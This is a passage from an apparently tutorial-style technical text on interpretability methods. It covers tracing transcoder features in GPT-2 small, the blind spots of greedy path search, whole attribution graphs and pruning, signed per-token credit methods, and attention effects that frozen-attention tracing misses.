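The researchers then looked at the feature's top examples, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" and "(Robinson et al., 1984; Starkstein et al., 1988)". None of them contradicted the guess.

The feature is somewhat broader than the pattern from the first trace. Another top example was "Res. 15, 241–247; 1978)", where page numbers come before the semicolon and the year comes after it. In weaker examples, the feature also activates on semicolons in parentheses that don't contain citations. The researchers traced only two strong activations, which can't show everything that activates the feature. A surname and a year helped activate it on the first prompt, but it can also activate without them in that order.

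#### The comma test

Many of the top examples had a comma before the year, but the search never found a feature for commas. Either the comma didn't matter or the search had missed it. The researchers tested this by running the model on one citation with and without the comma. They did the same with transcoders in place of all the MLP layers before the feature:

| Text | Original model | With transcoders |
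| --- | --- | --- |
| (Leisman, 1976; | 12.484 | 4.855 |
| (Leisman 1976; | 12.13 | 4.906 |

Removing the comma lowered the activation by about 3 percent in the original model and raised it by about 1 percent with the transcoders. At least on this citation, the comma hardly matters, which agrees with the trace.

On the first prompt, the comma's position supplied information about the surname rather than the comma itself. Without a comma, a head can probably read that information from the surname's last token instead. A large contribution from a position therefore doesn't mean that the word there is necessary, because deleting the word can change the path the information takes without removing the information.

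In the transcoder column, the comma still makes little difference to the feature, but the transcoders reproduce only about 40 percent of the feature's activation. A trace runs the original model, so errors don't build up from layer to layer in the same way, but a loss this large is still a good reason to calculate the error nodes before relying on the exact attributions.

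## What the greedy search misses

The search found no comma feature for the citation example, and a test showed that the comma hardly mattered. The search did less well in another blind case study, on feature tc8[235], which responds to the word "caught". The feature's activation depends heavily on the words before "caught", but the search found almost nothing there.

### The "caught" feature

The feature's activation exceeded 11 on 13 of 12,800 prompts, and Dunefsky and colleagues started with one of those 13. The search attributed almost all of the activation to the final token. The largest contribution came from a layer-7 feature, tc7[14382], which the weights connect most strongly to layer-0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch". Two more prompts gave the same result, so the researchers guessed that the feature responds to past-tense synonyms of "to catch".

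The top examples contained only forms of "caught", without synonyms such as "uncovered". In all of them "caught" was also a participle, as in "was caught", and never the main verb of its clause. The traces had given no hint of this. The researchers tested it with two short sentences, using the original model and then a version with transcoders in place of all the MLP layers before the feature:

| Sentence | Original model | With transcoders |
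| --- | --- | --- |
| He was caught | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| He caught the ball | 0.81 | 9.00 |
| Difference | 19.16 | 7.45 |

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so "the ball" can't affect the activation on "caught". Almost all of that activation depends on whether "was" comes before "caught". A trace that credits only "caught" identifies a word the feature needs but misses the effect of "was".

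Neuronpedia, a website that publishes information about individual features, labels this one "instances of the word 'caught'", which leaves out the same condition. However, the next tokens that the feature promotes include "cheating", "asleep", "red" and "between". People are caught cheating, asleep or red-handed, but these words wouldn't follow "caught" in a sentence about catching a ball. The list also contains tokens with no obvious connection, such as "Archdemon", so it is only suggestive evidence for the condition.

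The researchers then looked specifically for paths through "was" in "He was caught". They found attn1[0]@2, a layer-1 head reading from "was" (token 2, counting the start marker as token 0). It led to layer-0 features for "was" and related words, but Dunefsky and colleagues describe those features' attributions as mild. In the notebook they released for this case, they also discuss how the greedy search can miss some of the model's computation.

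Mild attributions do not easily explain a difference of 19 units. The transcoders may not capture some of the missing computation, the search may have ranked some of it too low, and some may act by changing the attention weights, which a later section covers.

### Distinctions that the transcoders lose

Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders shrinks the difference between the two sentences from 19.16 to 7.45. This loss of about 61 percent occurs before the search begins, so keeping more paths can't recover it.

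Most of the loss comes from "He caught the ball". The activation rises by 8.19 on that sentence and falls by only 3.52 on "He was caught". So the transcoders reproduce a strong activation after "was" but fail to keep the activation low without it. Perhaps the original MLPs suppress the feature when "caught" is the main verb, and the transcoders don't copy the suppression. Or the transcoders may write something that the MLPs never write.

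Because a trace runs the original model, its own loss may be smaller than 61 percent. To measure it, we can calculate what each layer's transcoder error contributes to the target:

error contribution = e′ · (MLP(x) − TC(x))

If the error nodes' total contribution, computed with the usual LayerNorm constant, differs by many units between the two sentences, the distinction comes from the error nodes and no feature in the trace can explain it. Replacing one MLP layer at a time can then help locate the problem. For a layer-8 feature, this takes eight runs per sentence.

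We can also trace the model with transcoders substituted in. This model has no transcoder error, so its remaining difference of 7.45 units must come from components the search can reach or from the attention weights. If the search still finds very little, the cause is pruning or frozen attention. But this explains the transcoder model, which responds to the two sentences much more similarly than GPT-2 does.

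Errors that look modest at each step can add up over a path. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss per step with a *completeness score*. This is the average share of incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, taken over the components in a trace of the model's prediction, with more weight on components that influence the prediction more. The score was 0.80 for a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features and 0.78 for one built with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. The scores for whole paths from the prompt to the prediction, given in the section on transcoders, were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37.

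Path length can account for most of that gap. The cross-layer paths averaged 2.3 steps, and 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60. The per-layer paths averaged 3.7 steps, and 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40. This calculation is rough because it treats every step alike and takes the path lengths from a separate comparison, but it suggests that losing about a fifth of the influence at each step is enough to lose more than half over a path of ordinary length.

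An error node also has no inputs, so a trace that reaches one can't continue. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

### Context that enters through a current-token feature

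The search can miss a distinction even when the transcoders represent it correctly. For tc8[235], the obvious feature to check is tc7[14382], the layer-7 feature that contributed most. Suppose this feature is more active when "caught" follows "was". The first round would attribute its whole contribution to the current token, because the feature is active there. Only the second round could reveal the part that came from "was".

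By then, the contribution from "was" has to compete with every other extension. This is how the second round in the invented example dropped the 0.72 units that reach feature A from token 3. In the output, A's only path leads to the current token's embedding, so A appears not to depend on context.

The researchers identified tc7[14382] from its weight connections to layer-0 features, which apply within one token position. Those connections would be the same whether or not an attention head also brought in information from "was", so this method couldn't have revealed that dependence. A quick check is to compare the activation of tc7[14382] on the two test sentences. If it drops sharply without "was", tc7[14382] is the feature to split next, and if it hardly changes, the context must enter somewhere else.

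Increasing N is the simplest remedy. In the invented example, N = 3 is enough to keep the 0.72. For a layer-8 feature like the ones traced here, on a 38-token prompt, a search with N = 100 and L = 5 needs at most 401 splits and about 80 million scores, which is still a small calculation. But it can return 500 paths for someone to read instead of 50.

Filtering keeps the output short. The separate list described in the previous section, for paths that have crossed to an earlier token, would have left room for contributions from "was". Filtering for paths through one particular word is even more sensitive, but it requires already suspecting that word. The researchers knew to look at "was" only because they had read the top examples and tested the two sentences.

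### Many small contributions

Context can also arrive in pieces that are each too small to rank. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10. Two components at the current token contribute 2 units each, and 60 earlier words contribute 0.1 units each. With N = 10, the search keeps both current-token components and eight of the words:

2 + 2 + 8 × 0.1 = 4.8

The current token accounts for 83 percent of what the search kept, but only 40 percent of the activation. Doubling N adds only one more unit. This slow, steady growth distinguishes the problem from a search that has missed one large contribution, which would gain a lot once N is high enough to include it.

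The ranking inherently tends to favour the current token in such cases. A word's identity often reaches the target through a few strong features, each ranked as a single candidate. Information from the context may be split among dozens of heads and source tokens, and each head-token pair is ranked separately.

Individual paths were a poor guide to feature tc8[479]. On the first prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues found that many earlier tokens contributed through many heads. They traced some of the largest contributions to layer-0 features, including ones for "estimated", "massive", "total" and "averaging". After three prompts, they guessed that the feature responds to phrases like "with a total estimated …".

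Many of the strongest examples fitted, but weaker ones often looked quite different. The feature responded to passages about economic statistics rather than to a particular phrase. The researchers remarked that they might have inferred this from how heavily attention was involved in every trace. The number of contributions was more informative here than the content of any one of them.

Recent work on larger graphs suggests how many small contributions a greedy search could miss. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 95 percent of the total influence, ignoring signs, which is typically 200 to 700 of the 600 to 5,000 features in a graph. These figures are only a rough guide because the graphs explain a model's next-token prediction rather than one feature's activation, and researchers prune them by each component's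 total influence instead of by single paths.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, to four different sizes. They counted everything they removed as error and recalculated the completeness score:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

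The smallest graph has 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. Doubling its size adds 0.12, but the last 99 nodes together add only 0.04. The 0.80 setting is the default, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it, so published graphs may routinely leave out a fifth of the influence.

The choice of ranking matters less with a large enough budget. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares several ways of ranking cross-layer transcoder features by their importance to a model's behaviour. The gap between the attribution-based rankings closes at about 400 features. A ranking based on removing one feature at a time did worse. Most removals had no effect because other features did the same job, so the method had to order most features at random.

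Adding up contributions before ranking them helps when reading 400 features is impractical. In the example with 60 words, the heads that attend to those words would have a combined contribution of 6 units and rank first. However, a total doesn't show which words matter, or whether they supply the same information.

### Inhibition and cancellation

The search ranks contributions by signed value, so it drops the negative ones, and increasing N doesn't recover them. An inactive feature scores exactly zero, which ranks above any negative number, and most of the 196,608 candidates for a layer-8 feature are inactive. N would have to exceed the number of zeros before the search returned any inhibitory contributions.

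When the search drops an inhibitor, it also misses whatever weakens that inhibitor. Suppose an inhibitor has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of −1, so it contributes −2 to the target. If its activation is the sum of 3 from one component and −1 from another, these contribute −3 and +1 to the target. The second component raises the target's activation by weakening the inhibitor, but the search never reaches it.

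Cancellation can push out contributions that matter. In the invented example, replace head 2's contribution of −0.4 with two contributions, 1.6 from token 1 and −2.0 from token 0. The target's activation is still 3.0:

| Source | Contribution | Kept by signed value | Kept by absolute value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 2, reading token 0 | −2.0 | No | Yes |
| Feature A at token 4 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
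| Head 2, reading token 1 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| Head 1, reading token 2 | 1.4 | No | No |
| Embedding of token 4 | 0.6 | No | No |
| Head 1, reading token 3 | 0.1 | No | No |
| Bias | −0.5 | Endpoint | Endpoint |

With N = 2, ranking by signed value makes head 2 look like a strong positive influence, and ranking by absolute value makes it look like a strong inhibitor. Head 2's net effect is only −0.4. Both rankings omit the 1.4 units that head 1 contributes from token 2, even though nothing cancels them.

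Ranking by absolute value is still better when inhibition is possible, but it needs a larger N because negative contributions also take up places on the list. Calculating each head's total as well shows how far its contributions cancel. The separate values are still useful, because an edit that affects only token 0 could remove the −2.0 and leave the 1.6.

No ranking can reveal an inhibitor that is inactive on the prompt. Suppose "caught" as a main verb activates something that suppresses tc8[235]. That suppressor is off in "He was caught", so it contributes nothing there, and a trace of the strong activation on that prompt can't show that the suppressor's absence matters.

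The reverse problem occurs when a feature's inactivity explains the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. A graph of active features leaves out the suppressed ones, so the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

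### Comparing minimal prompt pairs

A *minimal pair* consists of two prompts that differ as little as possible but give the target feature very different activations. We split the target's value on both prompts and subtract the matching rows. For a transcoder feature at the target's token, the difference is

(z₁ − z₂) × (d · e′)

where z₁ and z₂ are its activations on the two prompts. The connection strength is the same for both, apart from the LayerNorm constants. Anything that contributes equally to both prompts drops out, however large it is.

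Suppose we change only the word at token 3 in the original invented example, and the attention weights on the contributing tokens stay the same:

| Source | First prompt | Second prompt | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding of token 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Feature A at token 4 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Head 1, reading token 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Head 1, reading token 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
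| Head 2, reading token 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Head 2, reading token 3 | 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.98 | 2.02 |

The largest difference between the prompts comes from an inhibitory contribution that doesn't exist on the first prompt. The second largest comes from the 0.72 that reaches the target through A, which the greedy search dropped in its second round. Head 1's contribution from token 2, one of the two the search kept in its first round, accounts for none of the difference. To continue the trace, we would split A on both prompts and subtract again.

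The comparison explains only the contrast between the two prompts. Token 2 contributes 1.4 units to both, so the feature may well depend on it, but we can't tell from this pair. A difference in a head's row can also come from a change in what the head copies, in its attention weights, or in both.

The two "caught" sentences aren't quite a minimal pair, because "caught" is one position later in "He was caught". They also leave several explanations open. Sentences that keep "caught" in the same position would separate some of them:

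- "He never caught" contains the main verb, so the feature should stay nearly silent if the original finding is right.
- "He had caught" contains a participle in the active voice. A strong activation would point to participles in general, and a weak one to passives or to "was" itself.

A longer sentence such as "He was fast and caught the ball" would then test whether an earlier "was" is enough to activate the feature without a passive. Each test needs only one run of the model, so testing pairs is much less work than reading hundreds of paths. But someone has to think of the contrast first. For tc8[235], the contrast came from reading the top examples, which wasn't allowed until the end of the blind case studies.

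### Reporting the remainder

Whichever remedy one chooses, some contributions will stay out of the trace, and their size should appear beside the paths. The sum of the kept paths isn't enough. In the original invented example, the first round keeps 1.8 and 1.4, which add up to 3.2, more than the activation of 3.0. "107 percent explained" would be a meaningless result. A full account of the two rounds looks like this:

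| | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount to explain | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Kept contributions | 3.2 | 2.25 |
| Dropped, positive | 0.7 | 1.22 |
| Dropped, negative | −0.4 | 0 |
| Biases | −0.5 | −0.27 |
| Transcoder error | 0 | 0 |

The kept contributions, dropped contributions, biases and error add up to the amount in the top row. Sorting the dropped contributions by source token is also useful. Token 3 appears in none of the kept paths, but the search dropped 0.1 units from it in the first round and 0.72 in the second. That total of 0.82 would be a good reason to look at token 3 again. The search has already computed these scores, so making the list takes almost no extra compute.

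*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in diffusion models, also reports the error that pruning adds. Its pruned graphs have about 2.4 times fewer nodes and 10 times fewer edges, but the average relative error of the attributions is about 4 percentage points higher.

A single score can hide changes in what the graph contains. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures the share of transcoder features in a graph that closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. As pruning becomes stricter, that share falls in early layers but stays roughly the same in late layers, so the features that survive pruning aren't a representative sample of those that were active.

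Scores also depend on how many features a transcoder activates. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction error had the second-highest score for influence that passes entirely through features. It activated 452 features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring design, and the extra features gave the graph more routes that avoid error nodes. It therefore helps to also report the number of active features and the reconstruction error when comparing the remainders of two traces.

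## Computing the whole graph instead of searching for paths

A greedy search ranks paths one at a time, so it can drop many small contributions that together outweigh everything it keeps. We can avoid this by summing over all the paths before pruning. We calculate the direct link between every pair of active components on the prompt, then use linear algebra to total the contributions of all the paths connecting each pair.

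### Adding up every path

With the attention weights and LayerNorm constants frozen, the activation of each active feature is a sum of contributions from earlier components. We can write each contribution as a share of the activation it feeds. In the invented example, the current token's embedding directly supplies 0.6 of the target's 3.0 units of activation, a share of 0.2. It also supplies 1.5 of feature A's 2.0 units, a share of 0.75. Feature A in turn supplies 1.8 of the target's units, a share of 0.6.

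The shares go into an *adjacency matrix* M, with one row for each component that receives a contribution and one column for each component that sends one:

| | From embedding | From feature A | From target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To feature A | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| To target | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

M contains the paths of one step. Multiplying M by itself gives the paths of two steps, and here there is only one, from the embedding through A to the target, with a share of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The total over paths of every length is

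B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. (The usual letter for M is A, which is already the name of a feature here.) The entry of B from the embedding to the target is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. That is 65 percent of 3.0, or 1.95 units, which is the figure we got earlier by adding the two paths by hand.

The infinite series can be summed exactly. Contributions only flow from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph has no loops, and every power of M greater than the length of the longest path is zero. The formula can cover trillions of paths because it adds up the contributions at each component before following them further.

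If we only need the totals for one target, we can skip the matrix, because input-times-gradient adds up every path in a single backward pass. If we add the transcoders' errors back as constants, the contributions from components with no inputs of their own (embeddings, biases and transcoder errors) add up to the target's value.

These totals solve two of the problems from the previous section. Context that enters through a current-token feature counts towards the earlier word it came from, and many weak paths from one word appear as one number. The totals are also for words rather than positions, so information about a surname that passes through a comma counts towards the surname. The exception is information in a transcoder error, which can be traced back only to the position where the error occurs.

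### What absolute values change

Ameisen and colleagues build M differently. They take the absolute value of every link, then divide each row by its sum. Leaving out the biases, the target's inputs in the invented example are 0.6, 1.8, 1.4, 0.1 and −0.4, and their absolute values add up to 4.3. Feature A's inputs are 1.5 and 0.8, which add up to 2.3. The embedding's influence on the target is now

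0.6/4.3 + (1.8/4.3 × 1.5/2.3) ≈ 0.41

instead of 0.65. The calculation still includes every path, but 0.41 isn't a share of the activation. It is a share of all the influence that reaches the target, whether that influence raises the activation or lowers it.

The difference matters most when contributions cancel. Suppose a word adds 2 units to a feature along one path and removes 2 units along another. Its signed total is zero, which correctly describes its net contribution but hides both paths. With absolute values, the word gets a high score because both paths count. Ameisen and colleagues mention the simpler option of setting negative links to zero, but that removes inhibition from the ranking.

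Absolute values also keep the scores stable. If a feature has inputs of 5 and −4.9, its activation is 0.1, so the signed shares are 50 and −49. Taking absolute values and dividing by the row sum instead gives shares of about 0.51 and 0.49. Absolute values therefore make sense for deciding which components to keep, and signed totals for reporting how much each word contributed.

### Pruning by hand

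Kissane and colleagues used the same linearity in 2024 without computing a full graph. In *recursive direct feature attribution*, the method behind their "Dave" example, a person chooses which branch to follow:

1. Split an attention-output feature's value by source position, and choose a position.
2. Split the contribution from that position among the residual-stream features active there, and choose a feature.
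3. Split that feature's value among the earlier attention layers, MLP layers and embeddings.
4. Choose an attention layer, split its contribution among its own features, and start again from one of those.

Each split is exact apart from the autoencoders' errors, which appear as separate terms. However, the method stops at every MLP layer and leaves unchosen branches out of any total. It works well for exploring an example, but it can't show that the chosen branch matters more than the rest combined.

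### Pruning during the backward pass

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), Ge, Zhu and colleagues automate the choice. They use autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs of GPT-2 small and transcoders for its MLP layers. Their method, *hierarchical attribution*, needs one forward and one backward pass.

The standard approach finishes the backward pass, scores every feature by its activation times its gradient, and then removes the features below a threshold. Hierarchical attribution removes a feature during the backward pass, as soon as its score is below the threshold, so no attribution passes through it to earlier features.

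In the invented example, suppose the threshold is 1.85. Feature A has a score of 1.8, so both methods remove it. The standard method keeps the current token's embedding because its total score is 1.95, even though 1.35 of that passes through A, which has been removed. Hierarchical attribution stops at A, so it counts only the embedding's direct 0.6 and removes the embedding too.

Ge and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 prompts at 30 thresholds. For a given number of features, hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the model's output score. All 20 prompts came from one task, so the comparison doesn't show how large the advantage would be on other tasks.

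After pruning, the attributions of the remaining endpoints add up to the part of the target's activation that the pruned graph explains, so measuring it requires no further run. This assumes that every remaining feature stays active. If pruning has removed most of a feature's positive inputs, running the pruned graph could turn that feature off. The method also discards dictionary errors at the start, so a low total can come from poor dictionaries as well as from strict pruning.

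A fixed threshold shares some weaknesses with a greedy search. Any positive threshold removes inhibitory features, and a threshold of 0.2 removes sixty words that contribute 0.1 units each, even though they contribute 6 units in total.

#### Brackets and repeated words

Inhibition matters in one of the features that Ge and colleagues traced to earlier tokens. It is a feature of the layer-1 attention output that activates inside square brackets. They examined its direct contributions on the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4" and found that an opening-bracket feature from layer 0 did most of the work:

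| Token | Opening-bracket feature's contribution, as a share of the activation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 104.1% |
| 2 | 102.6% |
| 3 | 314.2% |

On average, about 84 percent of this contribution came through a single layer-1 head. The opening brackets' share can reach 314 percent because everything else adds up to about −214 percent. By the time the model reaches "3", the inner bracket has closed, and a closing-bracket feature suppresses the target. Ranking by signed value would find the opening brackets but miss the suppression that makes the feature less active after a bracket closes.

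Another feature activates on the second "Web" in "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." It raises the probability that "M" comes next. Most of its activation came from features on the first "M". One layer-0 feature supplied 35 percent, and seven others supplied another 33 percent. Most of this information travelled through one induction head. A search with a small N might have reported only the largest of these features, although the other seven together contributed nearly as much.

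Ge and colleagues used hierarchical attribution on *indirect object identification*, a task where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". They recovered much the same attention heads that earlier work had found GPT-2 small uses for this task, but found that swapping the first two names changes which features those heads carry. The model relies on a feature for a name that follows "and" when "Mary" comes second, and on a feature for the main person in the text when "Mary" comes first. A graph made only of heads would look much the same in both cases.

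### Pruning the finished graph

Ameisen and colleagues compute the links before they remove anything. Their *attribution graphs* contain the token embeddings, all active features, the model's most likely next tokens, and error nodes, which hold what the transcoders fail to reproduce. The error nodes make the graph's activations match the original model's exactly.

To find the links into a feature, the method runs a backward pass from that feature, blocking gradients at the attention weights, normalization constants and MLP outputs. This leaves only the direct links, which don't pass through any other feature. Repeating the pass for every feature fills in the matrix one row at a time.

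A link from a feature on one token to a feature on a later token adds up every route through the attention heads between them, including routes through several heads in a row. The heads themselves aren't components of this graph. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph links features for "Digital" to features that promote the letter D at the end of the prompt. These links show that "Digital" supplied the D, but they don't identify which head carried it.

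#### Nodes first, then edges

The pruning starts from B, calculated with absolute values. Each component's score is its influence on the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The program keeps the highest-scoring components until they account for 80 percent of the total score. It then scores each remaining link by multiplying its share of the receiving component's input by that component's score, and keeps the highest-scoring links until they account for 98 percent of the total. This typically leaves about a tenth of the components and one in 500 links.

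A cumulative cutoff adapts to how the influence is spread. In the previous section's example of two strong components and sixty weak words, a cutoff of 80 percent keeps both components and 40 of the words, whereas a greedy search with N = 10 keeps only eight words. The 80 percent is a share of the total of the components' scores, not of the activation. A path with five steps adds to the score of every component along it, so long paths count several times in that total.

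The printed pseudocode multiplies B by the output weights from the wrong side. The rows of B correspond to receiving components, so the scores should come from the rows for the output tokens. The pseudocode's order gives every component a score of zero, because output tokens don't send anything to earlier components. Using the transpose of B fixes this.

The same matrix gives the *replacement score*, the whole-path measure used earlier to compare cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Each row of M that has any inputs adds up to 1, and every path traced backward ends in an embedding or an error node, so the influence of the embeddings and the influence of the errors add up to 1. The replacement score is the embeddings' share. The published scores of 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness are for a single example graph, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", so they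 aren't averages.

Summing over indirect paths seems to identify important features better than using direct links alone. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Total influence tracked these changes better than direct links did, and direct links tracked them better than the features' activations did.

#### From the output to a single feature

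These graphs explain the model's next token, but the method also works for a feature. We read the row of B for the feature we want to explain, instead of the rows for the output tokens, and prune the graph using that row. For the citation feature, we would also cut the prompt off at the semicolon, since later tokens can't affect the feature's activation there.

Using a graph already pruned for the next token is riskier. A strongly active feature can have little effect on that token, so pruning may have removed the feature or most of its inputs.

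### Totals for each word without pruning

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, present a method called Unpack that gives each input token a signed total and needs no transcoders. It starts with each component's contribution to a prediction, called its credit, and passes that credit backward in two stages:

1. Divide a component's credit among the parts of its output. For an attention head these are the source tokens, and for an MLP layer they are the neurons.
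2. Divide each part's credit among the earlier components that produced it, in proportion to what they supplied.

The stages repeat until every path ends at an embedding. For an attention head, some of the credit also goes to the components that determined where it attends.

The program can list individual paths, such as one from a repeated name through an early MLP layer to a layer-8 head. There are too many to list them all, so it drops any with a credit below 0.001. It calculates the totals for each word separately, without dropping any paths.

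These totals are exact only given the rules for dividing credit. For example, the neuron from the opening section receives 2 and 3, subtracts 4 and outputs 1. Unpack ignores biases, so it divides the output in proportion to the inputs and credits them with 0.4 and 0.6. A transcoder trace would instead credit the inputs with 2 and 3 and the bias with −4.

Inputs that partly cancel require another rule. If a component's inputs are 5 and −4, dividing by their sum would give them 500 percent and −400 percent of its credit, and such factors multiply along a path. Unpack therefore divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example the divisor is 7.2, so the shares become 69 percent and −56 percent, which add up to about 14 percent, and the rest of the credit is lost. The rule applies when negative inputs make up more than a tenth of the absolute total, which is probably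 common, so the totals generally won't add up to the score they explain.

The rule is still necessary. In a test on 15 prompts, Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of words was no better than chance without it, while any factor from 0.2 to 2.0 worked about equally well.

#### Results on indirect object identification

The task gives a signed method something to detect, because the repeated name has two opposing effects. In the "Mary" and "John" example, the second "John" can help the model predict "John" by copying, but the model also uses it to recognise that the name is repeated and suppress it. Chen and colleagues ran Unpack on 100 prompts of this kind in GPT-2 small, and on control prompts with three different names. They measured each name's credit as a percentage of all positive credit:

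| Name | Prediction it is credited for | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First occurrence of the repeated name | The same name | 22.2% |
| Second occurrence of the repeated name | The same name | 7.3% |
| Third name in a control prompt | The same name | 23.9% |
| Third name in a control prompt | Another name in the prompt | 8.7% |

The second occurrence of a name gets less credit for predicting that name than a name in the same position gets for predicting a different name. This suggests that suppression cancels the whole benefit of copying. The first occurrence keeps its credit. The gap between the two occurrences also appeared in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in three of them the second occurrence had negative credit.

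Two other attribution methods also found suppression, but less of it. No independent measurement shows which amount is right, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that theirs is. In a separate test on 300 sentences, they removed words in order of credit and measured how the predicted probability changed. Unpack scored 0.085, and an existing method with unsigned scores got 0.084. Signs therefore helped little in ranking the words, though they make suppression visible.

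Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the heads that suppress the repeated name and compared each earlier head's share on the original and control prompts. A layer-3 head that detects repeated names lost 95 percent of its share on the control prompts, where no name was repeated. One layer-0 head started with a much larger share, which rose by 35 percent on the control prompts. Layer-0 heads contributed heavily whether or not the task was present, much as a bias would, so a large total does not show that a head is specific to the task. A complete sum therefore needs a comparison prompt, as a greedy trace does.

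Chen and colleagues started from output tokens, attention heads and MLP layers. The method could presumably also start from a feature's encoder vector, since the first step needs only a direction in the residual stream, but they didn't test this.

### Tools and their costs

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users test them by changing features. By default it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95 percent of the probability. Users can also ask it to explain the difference between two tokens' scores.

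In November 2025, the available transcoders covered these models:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Yes | No |

Neuronpedia runs the library in a web browser for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B, with no programming required. Running it locally requires a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for the larger models. GPT-2 small isn't on the list, so tracing the citation feature this way would first require converting the model's transcoders to the library's format.

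The cost depends mostly on the length of the prompt. The number of active features grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and each feature needs its own backward pass. The matrix has an entry for every pair, so it grows with the square of the length. At about a hundred active features per token, rough figures are:

| Prompt length | Backward passes | Matrix entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 tokens | 3,800 | 14 million |
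| 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 10 billion |

At four bytes per entry, the second matrix would take up 40 GB. Hanna and colleagues let users limit how many features the program traces back from. Ameisen and colleagues choose those features as they go, starting from the output. They trace back from the most influential features found so far, then recalculate the influence of everything they have found. They count features they haven't traced yet as errors.

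This method is also greedy, but it ranks features by their influence through all known paths instead of ranking single paths. A feature that looks unimportant at first can rise in the ranking when the program finds new paths through it.

Unpack doesn't require training transcoders, but its preparation time grows with the number of heads, the length of the prompt and the square of the number of layers. Listing its paths becomes much harder in deeper models, where a fixed cutoff can miss those made up of many weak steps.

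### When a greedy search is still the better choice

A greedy search is useful for finding which attention heads carried information to a feature, because it identifies the head at every step. An attribution graph merges all the heads between two features into one link, so it can't show that the year reached the citation feature through attn5[6] on one prompt and attn2[9] on another.

Path search also takes much less compute for a single feature on a long prompt. With N = 10 and L = 5, it needs at most 41 splits however long the text is, although each split covers more source tokens as the text grows. The result is also easier to read, because path search returns at most 50 paths with these settings, while a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of components and tens of thousands of links.

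The two approaches work well together for a single feature. One backward pass gives the signed total for every word, and a greedy search limited to paths from the highest-scoring words then shows how their information reached the feature. This removes the need to guess which word to filter for, as the researchers had to with "was" in the "caught" example.

The totals also help explain why a search failed. If "was" has a large total, the search pruned its paths too early, and a larger N would help. If its total is small even though removing it changes the activation by 19 units, keeping more paths wouldn't help, and the cause lies in the transcoder errors, in features that are inactive on that prompt, or in the attention weights, which all frozen-attention methods hold fixed.

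## When earlier tokens act by redirecting attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When Ameisen and colleagues traced this prediction with frozen attention, their graph showed features on the first "Sally" contributing to features at the end of the prompt that promote the same name. The graph correctly shows where the name came from, but not why the model attended to that token instead of "visiting" or "sad".

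Like "chalk" in the chalkboard example, the first "Aunt" directs an induction head to the word after it, "Sally", but the head copies nothing from "Aunt" itself. Attribution with frozen attention therefore credits only "Sally" and leaves out the match between the two "Aunt" tokens.

The same thing happens on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)", which is active on the correct option. But the model selects among the three options through its attention weights, so the graph doesn't explain why it chose B. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made their graphs essentially useless. Freezing attention weights is still common, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

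### One token's gain is another's loss

We can't simply add the missing influence to the trace as extra terms, because of the softmax. Take a head that can attend to only two tokens, with scores s₁ and s₂:

A₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), A₂ = 1 − A₁

Only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose token 1 would contribute 5 units to the target feature if it had all of the attention, and token 2 would contribute 1 unit:

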